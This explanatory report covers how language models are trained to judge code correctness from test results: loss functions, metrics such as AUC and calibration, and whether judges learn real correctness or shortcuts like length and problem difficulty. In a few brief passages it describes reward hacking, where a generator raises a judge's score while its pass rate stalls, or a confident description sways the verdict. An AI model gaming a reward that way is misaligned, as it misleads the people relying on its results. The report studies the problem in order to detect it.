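# Do language models trained on test results learn to judge whether code is correct?

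## How a language model is trained to judge code from test results

Programmers usually find out whether a program works by running it on tests, which are inputs paired with the outputs a correct program must give. A language model that judges code takes a programming task and a candidate program and, without running the program, outputs a score for how likely it is to be correct. Researchers make such a model by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. Here the examples are programs that have already been run on their tests. Each has an execution label, which is either pass or fail, or the share of tests passed (the pass rate). Researchers call the resulting model a verifier, a reward model, a ranker or a critic, and this report uses *judge* for all of them.

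It is much clearer how a model learns to judge code than what it learns. A label records whether a program passed its tests, but not why. Programs that pass may also tend to be shorter or tidier than programs that fail, or to solve easier problems, and a model can use any of these regularities to predict the labels during training. So it matters which programs are used for training, how they are labeled, and exactly what the training rewards.

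### Why anyone wants a judge when tests exist

A trained judge is useful because the tests that supply its labels cover only the training problems. The code that people want scored afterwards often has no tests, and even when it does, running them can be awkward. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a programmer who takes suggestions from a model inside an editor. To test them, the programmer would have to write tests for every request, install everything the project depends on, and run unfinished code that may not run at all. Generated code can also delete files, so it needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

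Making real software testable also takes a lot of labor and computing. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time making 2,438 tasks from real Python projects runnable, and the stored environments take up 6 terabytes. Where tests are missing, a language model can write some, but this is slower than scoring programs with a judge. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, measured 3.20 seconds per problem to generate and run tests on eight candidate programs, compared with 0.31 seconds to score the same number with a judge.

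Some tasks cannot be tested at all. A test for a sorting function can specify the exact output, but a request to make a module easier to maintain has no single right result to compare against. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, list such tasks as one of two weaknesses of automatically generated tests, along with poor coverage of the ways a program can go wrong. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, add that a pass or a fail is a crude signal. Two failing attempts get the same mark even if one nearly worked, while a judge can score them differently.

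One drawback, which Inala and colleagues acknowledge, is that a judge can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one. A test can also mislead, but its result is based on something the program did when it ran.

### From sampled programs to a trained judge

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with about 124,000 Python questions from existing datasets. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each one as a self-contained exercise and wrote around 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger coding model write a solution to each question and discarded every test that the solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left about 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests. The remaining tests agree with one model's solution to each question, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

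The researchers next collected programs of mixed quality by sampling 16 per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. In sampling, a model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 attempts can differ. This variation matters because attempts that all pass, or all fail in the same way, provide no contrast to learn from.

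Then they ran every program on the tests, recorded its pass rate, and paired better and worse programs for the same question. They kept a pair only if the better program passed more than 80% of its tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. They also excluded programs that passed no tests, because many of those had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package. Around 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions met these criteria; the remaining questions had none. Fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs took 24 hours on eight A100 processors. The trained model could score a new program in a single pass, without tests or a sandbox.

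Other groups make different choices when labelling programs, and these choices matter. Zhu and colleagues count a program as good only if it passes every test and as bad if it fails any, because a program with a high pass rate may still contain a real error. They also add programs written for other problems as bad examples. Venkatkrishna and colleagues sampled 50 programs for each of 4,903 competition problems, in Python, C++ and Java, and grouped them into lists of two to five with exactly one fully correct program in each. Weak generators can produce far more wrong programs than correct ones. Inala and colleagues had between 5 and 40 wrong programs for every correct one, so they gave the rarer classes more weight in training.

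### Three forms of judge

A **scalar reward model** gives each program a single number. Zeng and colleagues take the model's internal state at the last token of the program and pass it through one added layer that outputs the number, written r(x, y) for a task x and a program y. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first program is the better one:

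P(y⁺ better than y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y⁺ is the passing program and y⁻ the failing one. The training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two programs' scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a 3 on one problem may not be comparable to a 3 on another. Because both programs in a pair answer the same problem, anything that depends only on the problem, such as how easy it is, cancels out and cannot lower the loss. Features that differ between the two programs, such as length, naming and comments, do not cancel.

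A **yes/no judge** keeps the language model's ordinary output, which is a probability for every possible next token. The prompt contains the task and the program and ends with a question. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, who worked on mathematics and word puzzles, used "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Fine-tuning then raises the probability of YES after programs that passed and of NO after programs that failed, with the loss −log P(YES) in one case and −log P(NO) in the other. Zhang and colleagues took the probability of "Yes" as the score directly. Shum and colleagues divide by the total for both words, which removes whatever probability has gone to other tokens:

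score = P(YES) / ( P(YES) + P(NO) )

The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability that the program is correct, but whether it is accurate as a probability has to be tested. An older, related method, the classifier, produces a similar score from a separate output number z. It converts z into r = σ(z) and trains with the loss −log r for a correct program and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one. Both methods label each program separately, so the ease of the problem helps predict the label. If nine in ten attempts at easy exercises pass, a model can cut its loss considerably by giving high scores to every program written for an easy exercise.

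A **reasoning judge** writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained one by imitation. They gave a language model reference solutions, had it write step-by-step checks of candidate solutions, and fine-tuned the judge on the checks that reached the right verdict. To score a new solution, the judge writes an analysis v and then produces the probability P(Yes | x, y, v). Different analyses can lead to different verdicts, so they sampled 32 analyses and averaged the probabilities.

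The more recent way is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. No one has to supply model analyses. In the experiments of Venkatkrishna and colleagues the judge wrote 16 responses to each list of programs, and each response earned:

- +1 if its verdict named the program that passed all tests,
- 0 if it named another program,
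- −1 if it broke the required output format.

A judge that examines one program at a time is rewarded when its verdict matches the execution label. Whether the judge examines one program or chooses among several, the reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict gets the same reward whether the argument before it is good or bad. A judge that guesses between two programs would be rewarded half the time, which is one reason to use longer lists.

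### A small example

Suppose the task is to return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n. A generator, the model that writes the code, has produced two candidates:

```python
# Program A
def total(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

# Program B
def total(n):
    return sum(range(1, n))
```

Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument, so Program B leaves out n itself. This is an off-by-one error, one of the most common mistakes in programming. Suppose the programs are tested with n equal to 0, 1, 5 and 10, for which the correct answers are 0, 1, 15 and 55. Program A passes all four tests. Program B returns 0, 0, 10 and 45, so it passes only the first, and its pass rate is 0.25. The pair satisfies the rule of Zeng and colleagues because A's pass rate of 1.0 is above 0.8, the gap between the two pass rates is 0.75, and B passes at least one test.

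The invented numbers below show what training on this pair might do to a scalar reward model and to a yes/no judge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar scores r(A) and r(B) | 1.2 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| σ( r(A) − r(B) ) | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| P(YES) and P(NO) for A | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.08 |
| Yes/no score for A | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| P(YES) and P(NO) for B | 0.56 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.78 |
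| Yes/no score for B | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The scalar model starts with the two programs in the wrong order. The difference r(A) − r(B) is −0.3, which gives a 43% chance that A is the better program. The loss then pushes r(A) up and r(B) down, each with a gradient of size 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. By the time the difference reaches 1.5, the gradient has shrunk to 0.18, so pairs the model already gets right have little further influence. The yes/no judge starts with the programs in the right order, but only narrowly, and is far too confident in B. Its loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51 on A and −log 0.35 = 1.05 on B, so B contributes more of the correction.

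After training, both judges rank A above B, but we can't tell from the numbers what has changed inside the model. It may now track where the loop stops and compare that with the wording of the task. Or it may have learned to score `n + 1` inside a `range` more highly because that expression happens to go with passing in the training data. This habit gives the right answer here, but the wrong one when the task asks for the sum of the numbers *below* n, where Program B is correct and A is faulty. These two programs differ by only a few characters. Two programs sampled for a harder problem may differ in their algorithm, length, variable names and comments all at once, and the label doesn't identify which difference decided the outcome.

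### What people use the score for

In **best-of-N** selection, a generator writes N programs for one task, the judge scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

chosen program = the yᵢ among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r(x, yᵢ)

Zeng and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator. Taking the model's single most likely answer solved 40.9% of problems on average across their benchmarks. Using the 7-billion-parameter judge to choose among 64 samples raised this to 49.3%. A perfect selector, which always picks a correct program if the 64 contain one, would have reached 72.3%, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the generator, the figures were 55.2%, 57.8% and 78.9%, and the judge achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain.

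The judge's other use is to provide the **reward for training a generator**, the model that writes the programs (called the policy in reinforcement learning). The judge scores each program, and training updates the generator to make the tokens of high-scoring programs more probable. The standard alternative is to run the tests and give a reward of 1 to a program that passes them all and 0 otherwise. A judge makes it possible to train on problems that have no tests, and its reward can take intermediate values.

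Best-of-N selection depends only on which program the judge ranks first, so it makes no difference whether the judge confuses the fifth-best program with the ninth. In reinforcement learning, every score changes the generator a little, including the scores of mediocre programs, and the programs themselves change as training goes on. Shum and colleagues tested two judges of coding agents, which are models that work through a software task in many steps. The judges improved best-of-N results by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when their scores were used as rewards, training went smoothly with the first judge and became unstable and collapsed with the second.

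### How to measure a judge

**Top-1 accuracy** is the share of problems on which the candidate the judge ranks highest is correct. It closely matches best-of-N, but what counts as a good score depends on how many candidates there are and how many of them are correct. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five programs. Each list has one correct program, so random choice succeeds 32% of the time.

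**AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three correct programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct program scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The two judges from Shum and colleagues that looked interchangeable in best-of-N selection differed by 0.095 in AUC.

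Shum and colleagues compute AUC over all 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks together, so a correct attempt at an easy task may be compared with an incorrect attempt at a hard one. A judge that could tell easy tasks from hard ones, but not correct code from incorrect code, would score above 0.5. In best-of-N selection, where all candidates answer the same task, that judge would do no better than picking at random. A high pooled AUC is therefore weaker evidence that a judge can assess programs than the same AUC computed within each task.

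**Calibration error** compares confidence with results. One sorts the judge's verdicts into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of programs that were really correct, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

calibration error = Σ over bins ( share of items in the bin × | average score − share correct | )

In an example from Shum and colleagues, if programs that score about 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.3. Halving every score would ruin a judge's calibration but leave its ranking of programs unchanged. Calibration also worsened much more than ranking when Shum and colleagues changed the training mix from two successful examples per failed one to eight failed examples per successful one. The AUC on one agent's attempts fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, while the calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349.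 Calibration also depended on the amount of training data. A judge trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a judge trained on 100,000. Scores from a scalar reward model have no natural scale, so they must be converted into probabilities before their calibration error can be measured.

**Kendall's tau** measures whether a judge gets a whole ranking right, with programs ordered by pass rate as the standard. For every pair of candidates one checks whether the judge's order agrees with the order by pass rate. With C pairs in agreement and D pairs reversed, and no ties,

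τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of +1 means a perfect order, 0 an order that carries no information, and −1 a complete reversal. If a judge ranks four programs with pass rates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and swaps the middle two, five of the six pairs agree (C = 5) and one disagrees (D = 1). The value is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, even though the judge put the best program first. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which allows for ties. Ties are common in their rankings because their judges compare candidates two at a time and each candidate is ranked by its number of wins. Tau-b replaces the denominator with √( (C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂) ), where T₁ counts the pairs tied in the judge's ranking and T₂ the pairs tied in pass rate. They describe tau-b as an imperfect proxy for usefulness in reinforcement learning, where the order of the lower-ranked candidates also matters.

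### History: verifiers and rankers, 2021 to 2023

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) developed the method on school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final number. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to output the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain they compared to making the model 30 times larger.

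That paper already reported problems that still raise doubts about these judges. Some solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning and were labelled correct in the training data. The verifiers did not help when there was little training data, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the verifiers memorising the right answers before learning anything general about correct reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they inferred that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" that happen to separate one particular generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Performance rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then fell, as more samples brought more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

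Inala and colleagues applied the method to general Python programming in 2022. They drew 100 programs per task from each of several generators, ran them, and labeled the results. The labels could distinguish crashes from wrong answers, and more detailed versions also recorded the kind of crash or how the output was wrong. Judges trained on these richer labels did better than judges trained only on "correct" and "wrong". The ranker was small, with 125 million parameters. It was tested on validation problems that the generator, OpenAI's Codex, had solved at least once in 100 tries, and it raised the share solved by the first-choice program from 26% to 39.6%.

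On the harder test problems, which had no such filter, the improvement was from 3.8% to 4.5%. On the same problems, the share of first-choice programs that ran without an error rose from 59.6% to 73.4%. Much of what this judge had learned was therefore how to spot programs that would crash, and it was far less able to spot programs that would run normally but give the wrong answer. The rankers also generally worked best on programs from the generator that had supplied their training data, and worst on those from generators of very different size. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion about heuristics tied to one generator.

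Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, used a critic in reinforcement learning to judge code. Given a task and a program, the critic predicted one of four outcomes: a compile error, a runtime error, a failed test or a pass on all tests. The generator's reward still came from running the program, and was −1.0, −0.6, −0.3 or +1.0 for those outcomes respectively. The critic helped divide that reward among the program's tokens, because one misplaced space can make an otherwise correct program fail. At each token, it estimated the probability of the program's actual outcome, and the training update weighted the token by that probability. When generating code for new problems, Le and colleagues also used a critic to choose which failed programs to repair.

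In *LEVER*, Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023) trained small models to answer "yes" or "no" about whether a program was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the program's score. Each of these verifiers was about 0.5% of the size of the model that wrote the programs. They were early yes/no judges, though not judges in the strict sense, because their input included the result of running the program (the returned value or the error message). Ni and colleagues could therefore measure how much a program's text contributes without its behaviour by removing that result from the input. The share of problems solved then fell by 6.6 percentage points on a set of questions about tables, 5.6 on basic Python exercises, 3.0 on database queries and 1.2 on school mathematics. The two larger drops were on the datasets where more of the sampled programs crashed.

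Ni and colleagues' verifiers were better than the generators' own probabilities at ranking obvious mistakes near the bottom, but they were poorly calibrated on the top-ranked programs in three of the four datasets. The researchers suspected that these programs were too similar, in form and in the type and range of their results, for a small model to tell apart.

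## Three views of what such a judge learns

Researchers who train judges on execution labels disagree about what the judges learn. Some think that a judge learns, at least roughly, to tell whether a program is correct. Others think that it mostly learns surface features of the text, such as length, names, comments or layout, which can change without affecting the program's behaviour. A third group thinks that the answer depends on the judge's size, whether it reasons before its verdict, and the programs it saw in training. Hardly anyone holds one of these views about every judge, and much of the dispute is about how much of each a judge learns, but the arguments are easier to test when each view is stated without qualifications.

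### The argument that judges learn correctness

The label depends only on what a program does when it runs. Renaming every variable and deleting every comment doesn't change which tests the program passes. So a surface feature can correlate with passing but can't cause it, and it will eventually predict the wrong label. Each time it does, the loss goes up and training makes the judge rely on the feature less. With enough examples, the judge can keep the loss low on every pair only by working out what each program does.

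Varied training data should make a judge less likely to rely on superficial features such as length. Suppose one generator's correct programs tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones, while another's tend to be longer. A judge trained only on the first generator's programs can do well by favouring short code. If it is trained on equal numbers from both, and favouring short code is right 80% of the time for one and 20% for the other, then that rule is right half the time overall, which is no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues collected their training programs from a model at successive stages of its reinforcement learning, so the programs ranged widely in quality. Shum and colleagues mixed attempts by different models and concluded that the mixture helps a judge generalise. Zhu and colleagues also added programs written for other problems as bad examples, which serves a similar purpose.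 Such a program may be tidy, well commented and correct for its own task, so a judge can reject it only by comparing it with the task in the prompt.

If a judge has learned something about how code behaves, it should also work on code that looks different. Zhu and colleagues report that their judge helped select programs in five languages because, they say, it "implicitly models functional correctness", including the handling of edge cases. They argue that a correct algorithm has the same underlying structure in Python as in C++, so the skill isn't specific to one language.

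Zhao (2026) argues more generally in *Why Code, Why Now* that code suppresses shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine whether the program is correct. In Zhao's example, an image classifier can score well by using the background texture because nothing forces it to use the object's shape. A compiler, by contrast, rejects any program with broken syntax or mismatched types, however plausible it looks.

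This may well be true of the models Zhao discusses, which write code, but it doesn't carry over to models that judge it. The compiler checks the program but not the judge's score. In the pairs that Zeng and colleagues used, each program passes at least one test, so both run, and they differ in what they return. A judge that picks the right one because it is shorter gets the same credit as a judge that finds the bug.

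Zhao's account of feedback suggests that judging code is harder to learn than writing it. A model that learns to write code gets a correction at every token, while a pass or a fail is a single bit, which can show that a program failed but "not where or why". The 300,000 pairs of Zeng and colleagues contain at most 300,000 such bits, or about 37 kilobytes. Most of a judge's ability with code must therefore come from the language model it started as, and training on the labels probably does little more than select among things that model could already compute.

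The argument from varied data is also incomplete, because mixing generators removes cues peculiar to one generator but not cues common to all of them. If programs with a comment like "may not handle every case" fail more often whichever generator wrote them, ten times as much data will only strengthen the pattern. A judge that can recognise a generator by its style can also learn a separate rule for each one.

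### The argument that judges learn surface features

A judge can lower its training loss by using any feature that separates passing programs from failing ones, even if that feature has nothing to do with why they pass. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases as common shortcuts in reward models generally, and all of these have counterparts in code.

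Simple cues are also easier to learn early. Training changes the network in small steps, each meant to lower the loss a little. A preference for shorter programs can build up gradually and lowers the loss from the beginning. Tracing a program takes many operations that are useful only together, so learning half of them may not lower the loss at all.

Once a model has learned a simple cue, much of the training signal for learning anything better also disappears. Suppose a scalar reward model is trained on pairs of programs, and the shorter program is the better one in 80% of them. At the start of training, the gradient on the scores has size 0.5 for every pair. By the time the model gives the shorter program an 80% chance of being better, the gradient has fallen to 0.2 on the pairs where that is right and risen to 0.8 on the other 20%. People who think that judges learn correctness will point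 to that 20%. Whether the gradient from those pairs is enough for the model to learn to trace code before training ends is an empirical question.

A judge may also be unable to compute some things in the time it has. A scalar reward model or a yes/no judge sends the program through a fixed number of layers once, then gives a score. Suppose a program squares a number, adds one, takes the remainder after dividing by 9,973, and repeats this a thousand times. Each value depends on the one before, so finding the result takes about a thousand sequential steps, with no obvious shortcut. A network with 40 layers can perform far fewer, so the judge has to rely on something else, such as how similar-looking programs fared in training.

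Models can have trouble with long executions even when they are free to write out the steps. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language and formal rules for executing them. Under the ordinary rules, the models predicted a program's final values with up to 90% accuracy. The researchers then changed the rules, for example by making a plus sign mean subtraction, and also tested more complex programs. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When asked to write out the whole execution step by step, only a handful of models ever succeeded, and the best did so 35% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often rely on a symbol's usual meaning instead of the rules they are given.

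This evidence is suggestive but indirect for judges. The 11 models had no special training as judges, judges don't have to evaluate code in which a plus sign means subtraction, and a verdict doesn't require working out every intermediate step. The 90% figure is also slight evidence for the opposing view, because it shows that a model can often work out what an ordinary program returns. Many bugs can be found without executing the code. For example, a judge that spots the earlier off-by-one error by comparing the code with the task has learned something about correctness, even if it never runs the loop.

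Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) state the surface-feature view most directly in *R2E-Gym*, where they argue that a judge can use the sentiment of a coding agent's remarks as a proxy for correctness. Their judges chose less well when they saw only the final patch (the code change that the agent submits), although the patch alone decides whether the tests pass. But an agent's record also contains tool outputs, so some of what a judge gains from it may be evidence about the code rather than a shortcut. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, likewise describe methods that run no code as "prone to shallow cues", and they withhold the agent's reasoning from their own judge so that it can't sway the verdict.

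### Why undecidability does not settle the matter

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, including whether a program computes the function it is supposed to. These results may seem to prove that no judge can learn correctness, but they only rule out an algorithm that decides it for every program.

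These theorems rule out a method that is right about every program, but not one that is right about 95% of the programs that people and models actually write. The execution label is also computable, because it records the results of a fixed set of tests with a time limit. Venkatkrishna and colleagues left out problems whose time limit was above three seconds, so anyone can find a label in their data by running the program briefly on each test. Zhao similarly places the halting problem at the lowest of five levels of learnability, where no amount of data helps, and program testing at the second highest, where evidence can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right.

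Undecidability also applies to human reviewers, test suites and every other way of checking programs, so it gives no reason to think that a judge will learn length instead of logic. A judge is limited by how much computation it can do. Zhao notes that some functions, such as cryptographic ones, are computable but not learnable from examples. If a program's output depends on a cryptographic hash, there is no known way to predict it without doing the calculation. How much this matters depends on how often a judge is given such programs, and few everyday bugs may involve them.

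### A judge that counts tokens

An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose that the shorter program is the correct one in 80% of the training pairs, and consider three judges:

- One counts tokens and always picks the shorter program.
- Another traces what the programs do and is right 85% of the time, whatever the programs look like.
- A mixed judge can trace 40% of the pairs without error and picks the shorter program in the rest.

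Researchers test all three on new pairs from the same source, then on pairs of equal-length programs. Last, they return to the same-source pairs and add comments to the shorter program in each until it is longer than the other. The correct program is then the longer one in 80% of pairs.

| | Same source | Equal length | Shorter program padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts tokens | 80% | 50% | 20% |
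| Traces behaviour | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Mixed judge | 88% | 70% | 52% |

If the researchers instead padded only the correct programs, until every one of them was the longer, the token counter would score 0%.

On pairs from the same source, the token counter scores just five points below the judge that traces behaviour. The mixed judge beats both and would rank first on a leaderboard based on such data, although it can trace behaviour in fewer than half of the pairs. The other two tests reverse that order. The drop from the first column to the last also shows how much a judge relies on length. The token counter drops 60 points and the mixed judge drops 36, which is 60% as much, exactly the share of pairs on which the mixed judge counts tokens. Real experiments are messier, because a judge may use many shortcuts at once and padding may impair even a judge that traces behaviour.

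A judge that learns to trace still has an incentive to count tokens. A scalar reward model that guesses has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69. Using length alone can lower the loss to 0.50, and using the 85% tracing skill alone can lower it to 0.42. If the tracing errors are independent of length, using both lowers it to 0.32, so training favours a judge that does both. That judge follows its tracing whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy is 85% on all three tests. But it is 96% confident when tracing and length agree and only 59% confident when they conflict. On the padded pairs, where length misleads, it is right only 59% of the time when it is 96% confident. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this overconfidence, which could do harm when the score serves as a training reward.

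### The argument that it depends on the judge

The case for a mixed answer is that the share of pairs a judge can trace varies with the judge and its training, so it need not be 40%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and removed one part of the training at a time: long written reasoning, learning from wrong verdicts, or learning from the judge's own latest attempts. Learning from the latest attempts mattered most for the smallest judges, and long reasoning mattered most for the largest. A conclusion about what labels teach a small judge may therefore not hold for a large one.

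There are good reasons to expect this. Larger networks usually have more layers, so they can carry out more steps in sequence during one pass. A reasoning judge can write down a variable's value, read it back and compute the next value, so the length of loop it can follow depends on how much it is allowed to write. That ability weakens the argument about a single pass.

How well a shortcut works also depends on the training data. In the training lists of Venkatkrishna and colleagues, the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests, so a judge may be able to reject many of them for an obvious defect. In their hard test set, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests and looked more like the correct one, so a judge may need to trace what a program does even if it never had to in training.

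One objection is that the written reasoning may not produce the verdict. Venkatkrishna and colleagues themselves cite studies that found no causal link between a model's reasoning and its final answer. Another objection is that a larger network can learn subtler shortcuts. It might recognise the typical shape of a wrong solution to a familiar kind of problem, which would raise its accuracy on new pairs from the same source without any tracing. To show that larger judges trace the code, their scores must also improve where the shortcut fails, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues included a set of deliberately misleading programs. Their smallest judges did no better than chance on these programs unless they had more room to reason, while the largest judge, with the most room, lost little accuracy.

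### Problem difficulty as a second shortcut

A judge can raise its pooled AUC a lot by telling easy problems from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give each attempt the failure rate of its task, without using any information about the attempt itself.

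Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, and the predictor ranks these correctly. In 18, both attempts are at the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor gets the remaining pair wrong. The AUC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

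Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem has an AUC of exactly 0.5 within problems, but its pooled AUC can be almost anything. In the Django example λ is 0.18. With more problems it shrinks quickly, and if every problem has the same number of attempts, it can't be larger than one divided by the number of problems. In the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, more than 99.93% of pairs compare attempts at different tasks or by different agents.

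In Shum and colleagues' set of 500 tasks, at most 0.2% of the pairs come from the same task. If a judge went from guessing on those pairs to ranking them all correctly, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUC would rise by at most 0.001. In practice, a judge that reads code better would also do better on pairs from different tasks, but so would a judge that is better at recognising hard tasks. A higher pooled AUC could therefore come from either ability.

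This may help explain why two of Shum and colleagues' judges were nearly equal in best-of-N selection but not in AUC. Almost all of the difference in AUC must come from comparisons between tasks. The judges may have been about equally good at reading code, with one better at telling how hard a task is, though Shum and colleagues did not test this.

Difficulty alone can produce a high AUC. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied agents on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real software issues that Shum and colleagues also use. Scoring each attempt by the share of 16 other models that had failed the same issue gave a pooled AUC of 0.92. Their predictors that read the record of the attempt reached 0.62 to 0.63.

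Nobody could use that difficulty score on a new issue, because it requires other models' results. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor that used only the problem statement and reached an AUC of 0.786 on unseen tasks from this benchmark. Shum and colleagues' judges scored a similar 0.778 to 0.805 on one agent's attempts. The comparison is loose because the agents differ, but a predictor can reach an AUC in this range without reading any code.

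The gap between pooled and within-problem results appears in other work too:

- Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a maths problem. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496, no better than guessing.
- *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports 0.799 pooled and 0.583 within questions for one measure of a model's certainty.
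- Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that predictors of program correctness carried over to a new benchmark largely by picking out problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem.

Difficulty is still useful for deciding which tasks need more computing time or a human reviewer, and a judge that ignored it would give worse probabilities.

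A judge that compares programs for the same problem can't use difficulty as a shortcut, but it can still rely on recognising which model wrote each one. When Shi and Assunção's predictors had to identify which of two attempts at an issue had failed, they reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.61, while using only each model's overall failure rate gave 0.72. The predictors weren't told which model wrote which attempt, yet they scored 0.68 to 0.69 on pairs where the weaker model had failed and only 0.42 on pairs where the stronger one had. They seem to have learned to recognise the stronger models more than the failed attempts. The cleanest test therefore compares two programs that the same model wrote for the same problem, as Venkatkrishna and colleagues do.

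### Where the predictions differ

Under all three views, a judge can be accurate on new programs from the source it trained on, so that accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. The views differ on what happens when a shortcut stops working, or when something is optimized to raise the judge's score.

| | If judges learn correctness | If judges learn surface features |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong program passes weak tests | The judge often gives it a low score anyway | The judge scores it like other passing programs |
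| The problems, language or generator change | Accuracy within each problem falls a little | Accuracy within each problem falls towards chance, or below it if a cue reverses |
| The judge reasons before its verdict | It catches more bugs that need tracing | The explanation gets longer but the verdict seldom improves |
| Someone renames variables or adds misleading comments | Scores barely move | Scores move, and rankings can reverse |
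| A coding agent describes a bad patch confidently | The patch decides the score | The description decides the score |
| Researchers examine the judge's activations | They find a signal that separates right from wrong programs for one problem | They find signals of style, difficulty or authorship |
| A generator trains on the judge's scores | Its programs pass more tests as the scores rise | The scores keep rising after the pass rate has stalled or fallen |

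Those who think that what a judge learns depends on the judge expect results in both columns, moving from the right column to the left as judges get larger, have more room to reason and train on harder comparisons. They would be wrong if a large reasoning judge turned out to be as easy to fool with padding as a small one that answers at once.

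## What a passing label does and does not say about correctness

Code can pass a set of tests and still be incorrect, and researchers who study automatic program repair use separate words for passing and being correct. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it does what the software is meant to do in every situation it has to handle. Execution labels record plausibility, so how much a judge trained on them can learn about correctness depends on the tests.

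### What a perfect learner would learn

Suppose a yes/no judge had unlimited data and could compute anything. Its average loss is lowest when its score matches how often the label is a pass, so it would end up with

score(x, y) = the probability that program y passes the tests attached to task x

The judge isn't given the tests, so its score has to account for the range of tests that such a task might have. A correct program scores below 1 if such tests sometimes fail correct programs, and a wrong program scores above 0 if they sometimes miss the bug.

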